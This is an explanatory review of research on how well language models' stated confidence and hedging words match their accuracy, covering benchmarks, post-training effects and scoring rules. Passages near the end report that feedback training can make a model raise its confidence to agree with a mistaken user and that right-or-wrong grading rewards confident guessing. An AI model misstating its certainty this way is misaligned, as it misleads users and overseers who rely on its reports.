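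On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The wider margin raised the true chance by 82 points but stated confidence by only 46.

The models differed widely in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The five reasoning models, which developers market as working through a problem at length before answering, had an ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Nearly all of this difference came from the percentages the models stated, because their guesses were about equally good. The reasoning models' guesses had a 54.2% chance of being right on average and the chat models' had 52.8%, while the best possible guesses would have had 56.8%.

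Michael and colleagues also found that overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. For every 10-point fall in the best achievable chance of success, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. In Claude Haiku 3, it rose by 10 points, so the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The model stated an average confidence of about 80% for guesses with a 53% chance of being right.

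Reasoning and chat models are similarly calibrated on the other question sets, so reasoning doesn't appear to solve most of the problem. Averaging the published figures gives an ECE of about 0.065 for both groups on SciQ, and 0.10 against 0.12 on BoolQ. The division into two groups is also rough. Michael and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, yet it solved 97% of the logic puzzles, and its confidence in LifeEval responded to difficulty about as well as the reasoning models' did.

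Some models may also have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for figures from the tables, and it found strong signs of memorization in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and half of o3's. Memorization can't fully explain the low calibration error, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong signs of it in one response out of 751 and still had an ECE of 0.040. But the three models with the most suspicious responses have too few others to tell much about their calibration without memorization.

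### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern, which is called the hard-easy effect. People become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favour the view that the effect arises mainly from noise, meaning that people's confidence is an imprecise estimate of their chance of being right.

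Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on hard questions, 60% on medium ones and 90% on easy ones, but can only partly distinguish them. A sensible estimate would fall between the true chance for that question and the 60% average, say 45%, 60% and 75%. The model is then 15 points overconfident on the hard questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones, even though it has no general tendency to overstate its chances. The limits of the scale have a similar effect. If the true chance is 98%, a mistaken percentage can be far too low but at most 2 points too high.

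On this account, a model's average overconfidence depends partly on the questions in the test. Researchers who want to study errors need questions hard enough to produce some, and those are the questions on which models are overconfident. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast about his group's study, Trent Cash says the group chose harder tasks because chatbots would probably get straightforward questions right almost every time and be well calibrated on them.

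Noise probably doesn't explain the whole mismatch. If it only pulled estimates towards the middle, as in the example, the errors would cancel over the whole range of difficulty. They didn't cancel in LifeEval, where the models' confidence averaged 61% and the true chance averaged 53%. Michael and colleagues suggest that some of the excess arises because a model lacks relevant facts and has no indication that they are missing. Training may also contribute.

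Others had studied how difficulty affects models' confidence before Michael and colleagues, who call their evidence of a hard-easy effect in AI novel. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Xu, Wen and colleagues, found that the confidence of three models from 2024 was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Claude Haiku 3's nearly constant confidence in LifeEval is an extreme example of this.

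### Newer models on private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench in July 2026. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can have trained on them. A quarter are about physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns a mug with a hole in it upside down. The others ask for precise calculations, for particular words in well-known books, or for things that nobody could know without having been there, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and stated the probability that its answer was right.

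Brier scores, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the baseline for random guessing. This baseline is too strict for a model that is right between 25% and 75% of the time, and too lenient for the most accurate models. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24, which is worse than the baseline.

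It is fairer to compare each model's score with what it would have got by always stating its own accuracy. The table shows this comparison for the two best models, the human tester and the five models that fell short of 0.1875.

| | Right | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
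| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, 12 of the 15 models' percentages were better than a constant percentage. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were no better, Claude Sonnet 4's were slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were far worse. Of the two leaders, which both scored 0.103, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got more answers right and Claude Opus 4.6 benefited more from varying its confidence.

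Newer models mostly did better than older ones in the same family. From Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 to 4.6, the Brier score fell from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145, and ECE also fell. This fits the 2023 finding by Xiong and colleagues that calibration improves with capability. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model and one of Google's most recent in the test, did worst of all. Nearly all of its percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident about the physical scenes and the words in books.

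The stronger models made the opposite error on questions that nobody could know the answer to. They usually stated 25%, as if guessing blindly among the four options, but were right much more often. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others, and the models tended to pick those without raising their percentages.

With only 200 questions, small differences between models mean little. An accuracy of 76% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and repeating the same questions three times does not reduce it much. One person wrote all the questions, and others can't check them because they are private. The human in the table was one volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. That volunteer improved on the constant forecast by more than any model did, but we can't tell from one person's score how people in general would do.

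### What happens to confidence after a bad performance

Cash and colleagues examined whether chatbots can tell, as people often can, that a test went badly before anyone marks it. In three of their five studies, people and chatbots did a short practice round and predicted how many questions they would get right. They then answered the questions without learning the results and estimated how many they had got right. In one of these studies they identified 20 hand-drawn sketches, and in another they answered 22 trivia questions that would be hard to look up, each with two possible answers.

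| | Predicted | Actually right | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | |
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | |
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini identified fewer than one in twenty sketches on average, yet its estimate of its own success rose afterwards. GPT-4 did much better at the task, but its estimate also rose when it should have fallen slightly. The study's results are more mixed than Carnegie Mellon University's news release about it, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reports that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations. Both Claude models estimated their performance more accurately after the trivia questions than before. On questions about an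 unnamed university, Haiku's estimates also became more accurate, but Sonnet 3.7's became less accurate. The people's estimates did not improve on the trivia, where their estimate afterwards was below the 11 correct answers they could have expected from guessing.

These chatbots date from 2024 and early 2025, and Gemini 1.5 Flash may have been unusually bad at reading drawings. Even so, the result is a reason to check a chatbot's work rather than just ask it how well it did, as people often do, since its estimate can be less accurate after the task than before it.

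### Models from 2026

More recent models can still state nearly the same confidence on easy and hard tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The models could search the files and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

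When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. With irrelevant documents added, it still stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, and 81% of those were right. The same model appeared almost perfectly calibrated on a separate quiz about reading charts, where its average confidence was 97.9% and 97.1% of its answers were right.

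Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale. With the irrelevant documents included, it was right on 89% of the answers it rated 90 or above, 65% of those it rated in the eighties, and only one of the six it rated below 60. Ranking the answers by these broad bands gives an AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the chart quiz, however, Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% confidence when it was right 97% of the time.

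The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because of how the answers were graded. Sánchez's program sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting a few such equivalents changed 46 grades across all the models, about 3% of the total, all from wrong to right. Under the original grading, the six models had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers in the fuller folder. Under a provisional regrading, this fell to about 50%. Sánchez, who works for a company called Toryx, therefore declines to rank the models. The safer conclusion is that confident wrong answers were common, since this held under every grading method he tried. He did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and two models from the same year differed so much that we can't assume his figures apply to them.

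A developer may also report how often a model abstains, or declines to answer. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Abstaining also signals uncertainty, but a change in how often a model abstains does not show whether the answers it marks "90%" are right nine times in ten. No model abstained in Sánchez's test.

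### How closely confidence follows correctness

LifeEval reports the highest correlation in these studies. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. These figures aren't comparable with those from an ordinary test, where each answer is either right or wrong. On such a test, a perfectly calibrated model that is 30% sure of half its answers and 70% sure of the rest would have a correlation of only 0.4 between its confidence and being right, and an AUROC of 0.70.

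Cash and colleagues measured AUROC for individual answers in all five of their studies. Random ranking would give 0.5. The chatbots scored 0.74 to 0.76 on the sketches, 0.48 to 0.65 on the trivia and 0.52 to 0.58 on the facts about the unnamed university. People did about as well, at 0.79, 0.50 and 0.52. Gemini's confidence in individual sketches had an AUROC of 0.74, although its estimate of how many it got right in total was wildly wrong. That AUROC is imprecise because Gemini got so few sketches right.

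A model's average confidence can also match its accuracy even when its confidence in each answer does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini predicted the winners of nine Oscars in 15 separate attempts. On average, it estimated that it would get 6.13 right, and it got 6.13 right. Its AUROC was only 0.58, so its confidence gave little help in finding the predictions that would fail. All 15 attempts also covered the same nine awards, so the matching averages are weaker evidence of good calibration than they appear.

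On professional examinations, older models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o answered 237 questions and got 71 wrong, an error rate of 30%. It gave 232 of its answers a confidence score of 8 or more, and 29% of those were wrong. Checking only the answers scored below 8 would have caught four of the 71 errors. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports a similar result on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical examinations. The models tended to state confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were more often high for right answers than for wrong ones.

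Stated confidence seems to match correctness best when the question shows how difficult it is. Guessing when a person will die to within 20 years is easier than guessing to within one, and a model can infer this from the wording without having the answer. A question about an obscure fact or a drug dose gives no similar sign of whether the model has learned the answer correctly, and many models state a high percentage whether or not they have.

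## Do words such as "probably" and "I think" mark the answers that are wrong?

Hedges mark some wrong answers, but hedging is only weakly linked to error in most recent tests, and many wrong answers have no hedge. Users who don't ask a chatbot for a percentage can judge its confidence only from its wording, so they can easily miss these errors.

A model's hedges can match its internal confidence and still miss many of its errors. Suppose a model writes "I think" only when its answer changes from one attempt to the next. Of 100 answers, 70 come out the same every time, but 20 of those are false because the model has learned some common misconceptions. The other 30 vary, and 15 of them are false. The model hedges only the 30 that vary, so its hedges match its internal confidence. Yet 20 of its 35 errors have no hedge, so a reader who checks only the hedged answers will miss more than half of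 the errors.

Conversely, a model's hedges can match its errors but not its internal confidence. For example, a model could hedge everything it writes about medicine, where it is often wrong, even when it gives the same answer every time. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether hedges match errors and whether they match internal confidence.

### Do hedges match internal confidence?

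Two papers from 2024 drew attention to models that answer assertively when they are unsure. Later papers cite *Relying on the Unreliable*, by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, for the finding that models seldom express uncertainty and are often overconfident. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, by Yona, Aharoni and Geva, introduced a score for how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence.

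*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains how the score works. Each claim in an answer gets a number from 0 to 1 for how sure it sounds, which Yona and colleagues call its decisiveness. A second number gives the model's internal confidence in the claim, based on agreement among repeated answers. Then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

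The final score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence, so a model can't score well just by having high internal confidence in most of its claims. A model that always sounds completely sure gets 0.9 for a claim with an internal confidence of 0.9, but only 0.1 for one at 0.1. Its average score over the whole range is 0.5. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which is at best moderately better than never hedging.

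This score depends on how sure the words sound to people. A model might write "perhaps" when it is fairly sure, and a reader could learn to allow for that if the model did it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether each model uses such words consistently, even if not in the way people do. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions.

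For each answer, Liu and Cohan had the model answer the same question 20 more times. Another model judged whether each new answer contradicted the original. The original answer's internal confidence was 1 if none did and 0.5 if half did. They then averaged the internal confidence of all sentences containing a particular hedge. The table shows some of these averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

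| Hedge | Obscure people and works (PopQA) | Short, difficult facts (SimpleQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science exams (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Internal confidence is higher when an answer to a science question contains "possibly" than when an answer about an obscure film contains "probably". Even within one column, the words are not always in the order a reader would expect. On the short, difficult facts, "might" goes with higher confidence than "probably".

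Liu and Cohan measured how stable these averages are by using them to predict the internal confidence of new sentences. If "probably" averaged 0.80 on one batch of questions and a sentence with "probably" from another batch has an internal confidence of 0.95, the prediction is off by 0.15. Each model's average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 when both batches came from the same question set, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from different sets.

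The smaller errors within one set don't show that the hedges have distinct meanings. If every hedge goes with an internal confidence of about 0.9, predictions will be accurate whichever word the model picks. Liu and Cohan found something like this in most models, where the averages for different hedges were close together. Larger models used their hedges more consistently but did not separate them more clearly.

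Liu and Cohan also ranked the hedges by internal confidence and compared the rankings between question sets. A correlation of 1 means the order stays the same, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The rankings initially included "no hedge" as an item. Removing it lowered the correlation for 11 of the 13 models, including from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Whether a model hedges therefore carries more information about its internal confidence than which hedge it picks.

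A model's internal confidence can be higher when it hedges than when it doesn't. In an example from GPT-5's answers to science questions, sentences with "most likely" had an average internal confidence of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for sentences with no hedge.

The instructions to the models make these results harder to apply to ordinary chats. Liu and Cohan write that they told the models to hedge when uncertain, but their printed prompt always asks for "only your hedged answer". So Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, even though its internal confidence was 1. The program that identified hedges also counted words such as "often", which can describe how frequently something happens rather than how sure the model is.

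### What numbers do models attach to these words?

Models can translate probability words into numbers much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked about each expression ten times and compared the results with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 older studies of people.

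On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The models also gave higher numbers than people for both "likely" and "unlikely", so a reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" may imagine a smaller risk than the number the model would give. The gap between models and people was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive.

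They also checked whether each model's translations were consistent in both directions. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and asked separately what number that word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 points for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Four of the 19 models did worse than they would have by answering 50 every time, which would give an average error of 25 points.

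Asking a model to translate "likely" into a percentage tests how it understands the word, without attaching the word to an answer that could be right or wrong. A model that translates "likely" as 70% may still use it for answers that are right only half the time.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to express uncertainty in words when answering science questions. They then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were right. The table compares some of these values with averages from studies of people.

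| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

In these answers, "I think" was a better sign of correctness than "very likely". But the exact values deserve little weight. Duan and colleagues fitted them on a few hundred questions, and some phrases share the same value, such as "confident" and "sure" at 0.839. Taken literally, the zero for "likely" would mean that an answer with that word had no chance of being right. It is safer to treat the values as a rough ranking of the phrases for one model on one set of questions.

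Duan and colleagues also scored answers using the human averages. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41. Random ranking would give 0.5, so GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to be worded slightly more confidently than its right ones.

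### Are hedged answers wrong more often?

In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time but hedged 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged response was wrong, nearly 90% of the wrong responses had no hedge.

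*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models hedge unprompted. In May 2026, five open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions, and two raters coded the wording of the answers. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed three-quarters of the errors. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged answers and about 44% of all answers. As a predictor of errors, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

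The true share of wrong answers with no hedge is probably somewhat lower, because the raters grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no commercial models, and they set the models to reason as little as possible.

They also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of referred to him only as "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases and guessed in the rest. Their guesses were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for answers to the full questions. But the models hedged 27% of their wrong guesses and 22% of their wrong answers to the full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They stated what they had assumed or mentioned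 that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 guesses.

On a specialist subject, hedging may be unrelated to errors. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about magnetic resonance imaging, examined 5,460 free-text responses from four models. Hedging predicted which responses were wrong no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026). In its answer format, the model gives what it knows from memory as a separate "as far as I know" claim. The table groups these claims by wording for one Qwen model and one Llama model.

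| Wording | Qwen: claims | Qwen: wrong | Llama: claims | Llama: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 20% | 1,025 | 29% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 58% | 484 | 49% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 72% | 237 | 70% |
| None of these | 1,758 | 41% | 712 | 39% |

In the table, claims with "not sure" or "possibly" were wrong more than twice as often as claims with "certainly". This is compatible with Liu and Cohan's finding that the ranking of hedges is unstable. They ranked individual phrases across several sets of questions, while the table groups many phrases into three broad levels on a single set. They also found signs that models distinguish a few broad levels of confidence.

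Even so, the doubtful wording in the second and third rows appears in only about 14% of Qwen's wrong claims and 41% of Llama's. Qwen's hedges are a fairly good guide when they appear, but Qwen usually doesn't hedge.

The error rates in the table may not hold for other questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured the accuracy of answers containing each hedge and found that it shifted with the model's overall accuracy when the questions changed, as base rates would predict. The ranking of the hedges by accuracy was also inconsistent.

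### Hedges with other purposes

If a model adds a phrase equally often to right and wrong answers, an answer with the phrase is just as likely to be wrong as one without it. This can be true of several common kinds of hedge.

Hedging words don't always signal doubt, partly because people also use them to be polite. Ulmer and colleagues give the example "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which a speaker could say politely while being certain that the listener had misunderstood. A chatbot that finds a plain mistake in someone's arithmetic might likewise write "I think there may be a small slip in the third line" to soften the criticism.

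Hedging customs also differ between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of the uncertainty phrases GPT-4o wrote in Japanese weakened the claim. Phrases that strengthened it made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match those linguists have documented. GPT-4o's accuracy may also differ between languages, but a reader can't infer that from the hedges alone.

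People also hedge more when the consequences are serious, according to Ulmer and colleagues, for example when they discuss bad financial decisions. Warnings in chatbot answers can similarly depend on the stakes rather than the chance of error. Sadi and colleagues asked their five models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. About 91% of the answers included a safety caveat. When the user claimed to be a patient with a new prescription, 99% did, even though some of the questions were about ladders or grease fires. Sadi and colleagues did not grade these answers, but there is no obvious reason why a new prescription would make an answer about ladders less likely to be true. A standard line such as "consult a doctor" may be good advice, but if it appears in nearly every answer, it does not help readers find the wrong ones.

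A phrase such as "some people argue" may reflect disagreement among people rather than a chatbot's uncertainty about a fact. A chatbot may use it, for example, when someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Sadi and colleagues' raters judged 68% of the answers to clearly worded opinion questions to be balanced between views. These questions have no answer key, so an error rate can't be calculated for the answers. The same phrasing can mislead if a model uses it for a well-established fact within a controversial subject, because it makes a correct answer look doubtful.

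### What an unhedged answer can show

The absence of a hedge is good evidence that an answer is right only if the model hedges nearly all its wrong answers. If *w* and *r* are again the shares of wrong and right answers that the model hedges, an answer without a hedge has odds of error equal to

base-rate odds of error × (1 − w) / (1 − r)

Sadi and colleagues' models left 75.3% of their wrong answers and 88.9% of their right answers unhedged, so the fraction is 0.753/0.889, or about 0.85. The absence of a hedge therefore lowered the odds of error by only about 15%, and 40% of the unhedged answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers. If the models had hedged 95% of their wrong answers and still hedged 11% of their right ones, about 4% of the unhedged answers would have been wrong.

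Reasoning models tend to be right when the text they write before their final answers contains no hedges. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) looked for hedges in this text, or in summaries of it, for seven models on difficult multiple-choice and reasoning questions. In the 1,384 cases without hedges, the final answer disagreed with the answer key only 54 times, or 4%. The paper checked these 54 by hand and attributed all but eight to faulty answer keys, differences in format or ambiguous questions. Because it checked only the disagreements, it would have missed wrong answers that matched a faulty key, but even 4% is a low error rate.

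Only about 18% of the full reasoning texts and 35% of the summaries contained no hedges. Models usually express some doubt while they work through a problem, so the absence of hedges in their reasoning is informative. It is less informative in a final answer, because models often leave hedges out there whether they are right or wrong. A confident final sentence can also follow reasoning that was full of doubt, so a user who sees only that sentence can't apply the 4% figure to it.

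In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Qwen's unhedged claims were wrong 41% of the time, compared with 20% for claims it called certain or confident. They were still wrong less often than claims it marked "likely". A reader who treats every plain statement as a confident one will therefore trust many of them too much.

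## Why does a model's expressed confidence depart from its accuracy?

A language model learns to write "I'm 90% sure" much as it learns to write anything else, and most of its training does not check whether the number is right. Some later training makes the mismatch between confidence and accuracy worse by rewarding answers that sound sure. Models also contain information about their own accuracy that they don't express, but even an accurate report of their internal confidence would miss the mistakes they make consistently.

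### Confidence is part of the text

When people write "I'm 90% sure", they are describing their own knowledge. A model trained on their text can learn that "90%" is common in such sentences without learning which of its own answers are 90% likely to be right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes an earlier study of phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think". The results suggested that models' confidence scores imitate the language of their training text rather than reflect the models' uncertainty.

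Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the sources of stated confidence in the training data of models whose developers publish it. For each test question, they found ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence level and the number the model gave. They then estimated which examples had more influence on the stated confidence. An example counted as influential if training on it would change the model in a similar direction to training on the confidence statement.

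In OLMo2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the examples about the question had more influence than generic talk of confidence in about 44% of these comparisons. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, they did in about 59%. These results give the imitation theory only modest support. The percentages hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that the comparison reveals little about why a model wrote 90% rather than 60%.

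Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked two models for their confidence in the same answers to 100 trivia questions, using differently worded prompts with equivalent meanings. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% threshold. Yet they separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.95. That figure is rough because each model made fewer than ten errors, but a model's learned statements of confidence can evidently track its errors closely on some questions.

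### What post-training does to calibration

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by giving it example answers and rewarding it when it answers well.

Pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities accurate, even though nobody asks it to state its confidence. Training usually penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, the model gives the answer it rates more likely a probability of 70%, but that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.696. If it lowered the probability to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673, so training pushes the probability down towards the true rate.

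Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this idea to explain why agreement among a base model's repeated answers can be well calibrated. Their argument combines a proof with a conjecture that pretraining finds all such easy improvements. They tested models with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, grouping replies that meant the same thing. When base models answered in a word or a sentence, agreement was a good guide to how often they were right. It was less reliable after post-training, and also when base models reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the second result by arguing that a model can adjust its probability of giving an answer only if it can predict that answer before it starts to write, which it often can't do when it has to work through the problem first.

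OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an early example of training that harmed calibration. It compared the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the later version was less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two charts.

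Newer models show the same change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It also tested the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table shows averages over the six models.

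| Version | Right | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.608 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat format added a little to both effects. The figures in the last column are so high partly because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model all four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct, so three-quarters of the answers it judged were wrong. A model that always wrote "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75. But the base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated while their answer probabilities were well calibrated, so post-training can't be the only cause of the poor stated percentages.

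The same experiments suggest that models favour answers presented as their own. On average, models stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The difference ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. This improved calibration in their test, but three-quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that lowered the stated confidence would have improved it.

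What post-training rewards may partly explain the gap. Developers often train a "reward model" to score answers by human preference. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that these models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that training on human feedback can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user. Such a model will sound surer when the user is convinced, even if the user is mistaken.

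How much post-training damages calibration depends on the method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training a small Qwen model on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers and uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, gave well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning and a method based on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning apparently repaired some earlier damage. But supervised fine-tuning isn't always harmless. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that attributed miscalibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

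### Guessing pays when "I don't know" earns nothing

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that models guess for the same reason students do on exams. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing never lowers the average score, however small the chance of being right, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to produce a model that always answers.

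Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests of language models and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a rubric that gave partial credit.

They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and stating the confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. If *q* is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

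q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, each error costs three points, and a guess with a 30% chance loses 1.8 points on average. (The paper prints a penalty of two points for this threshold, but its own formula gives three.)

The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains when it is unsure, and the other guesses.

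| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |

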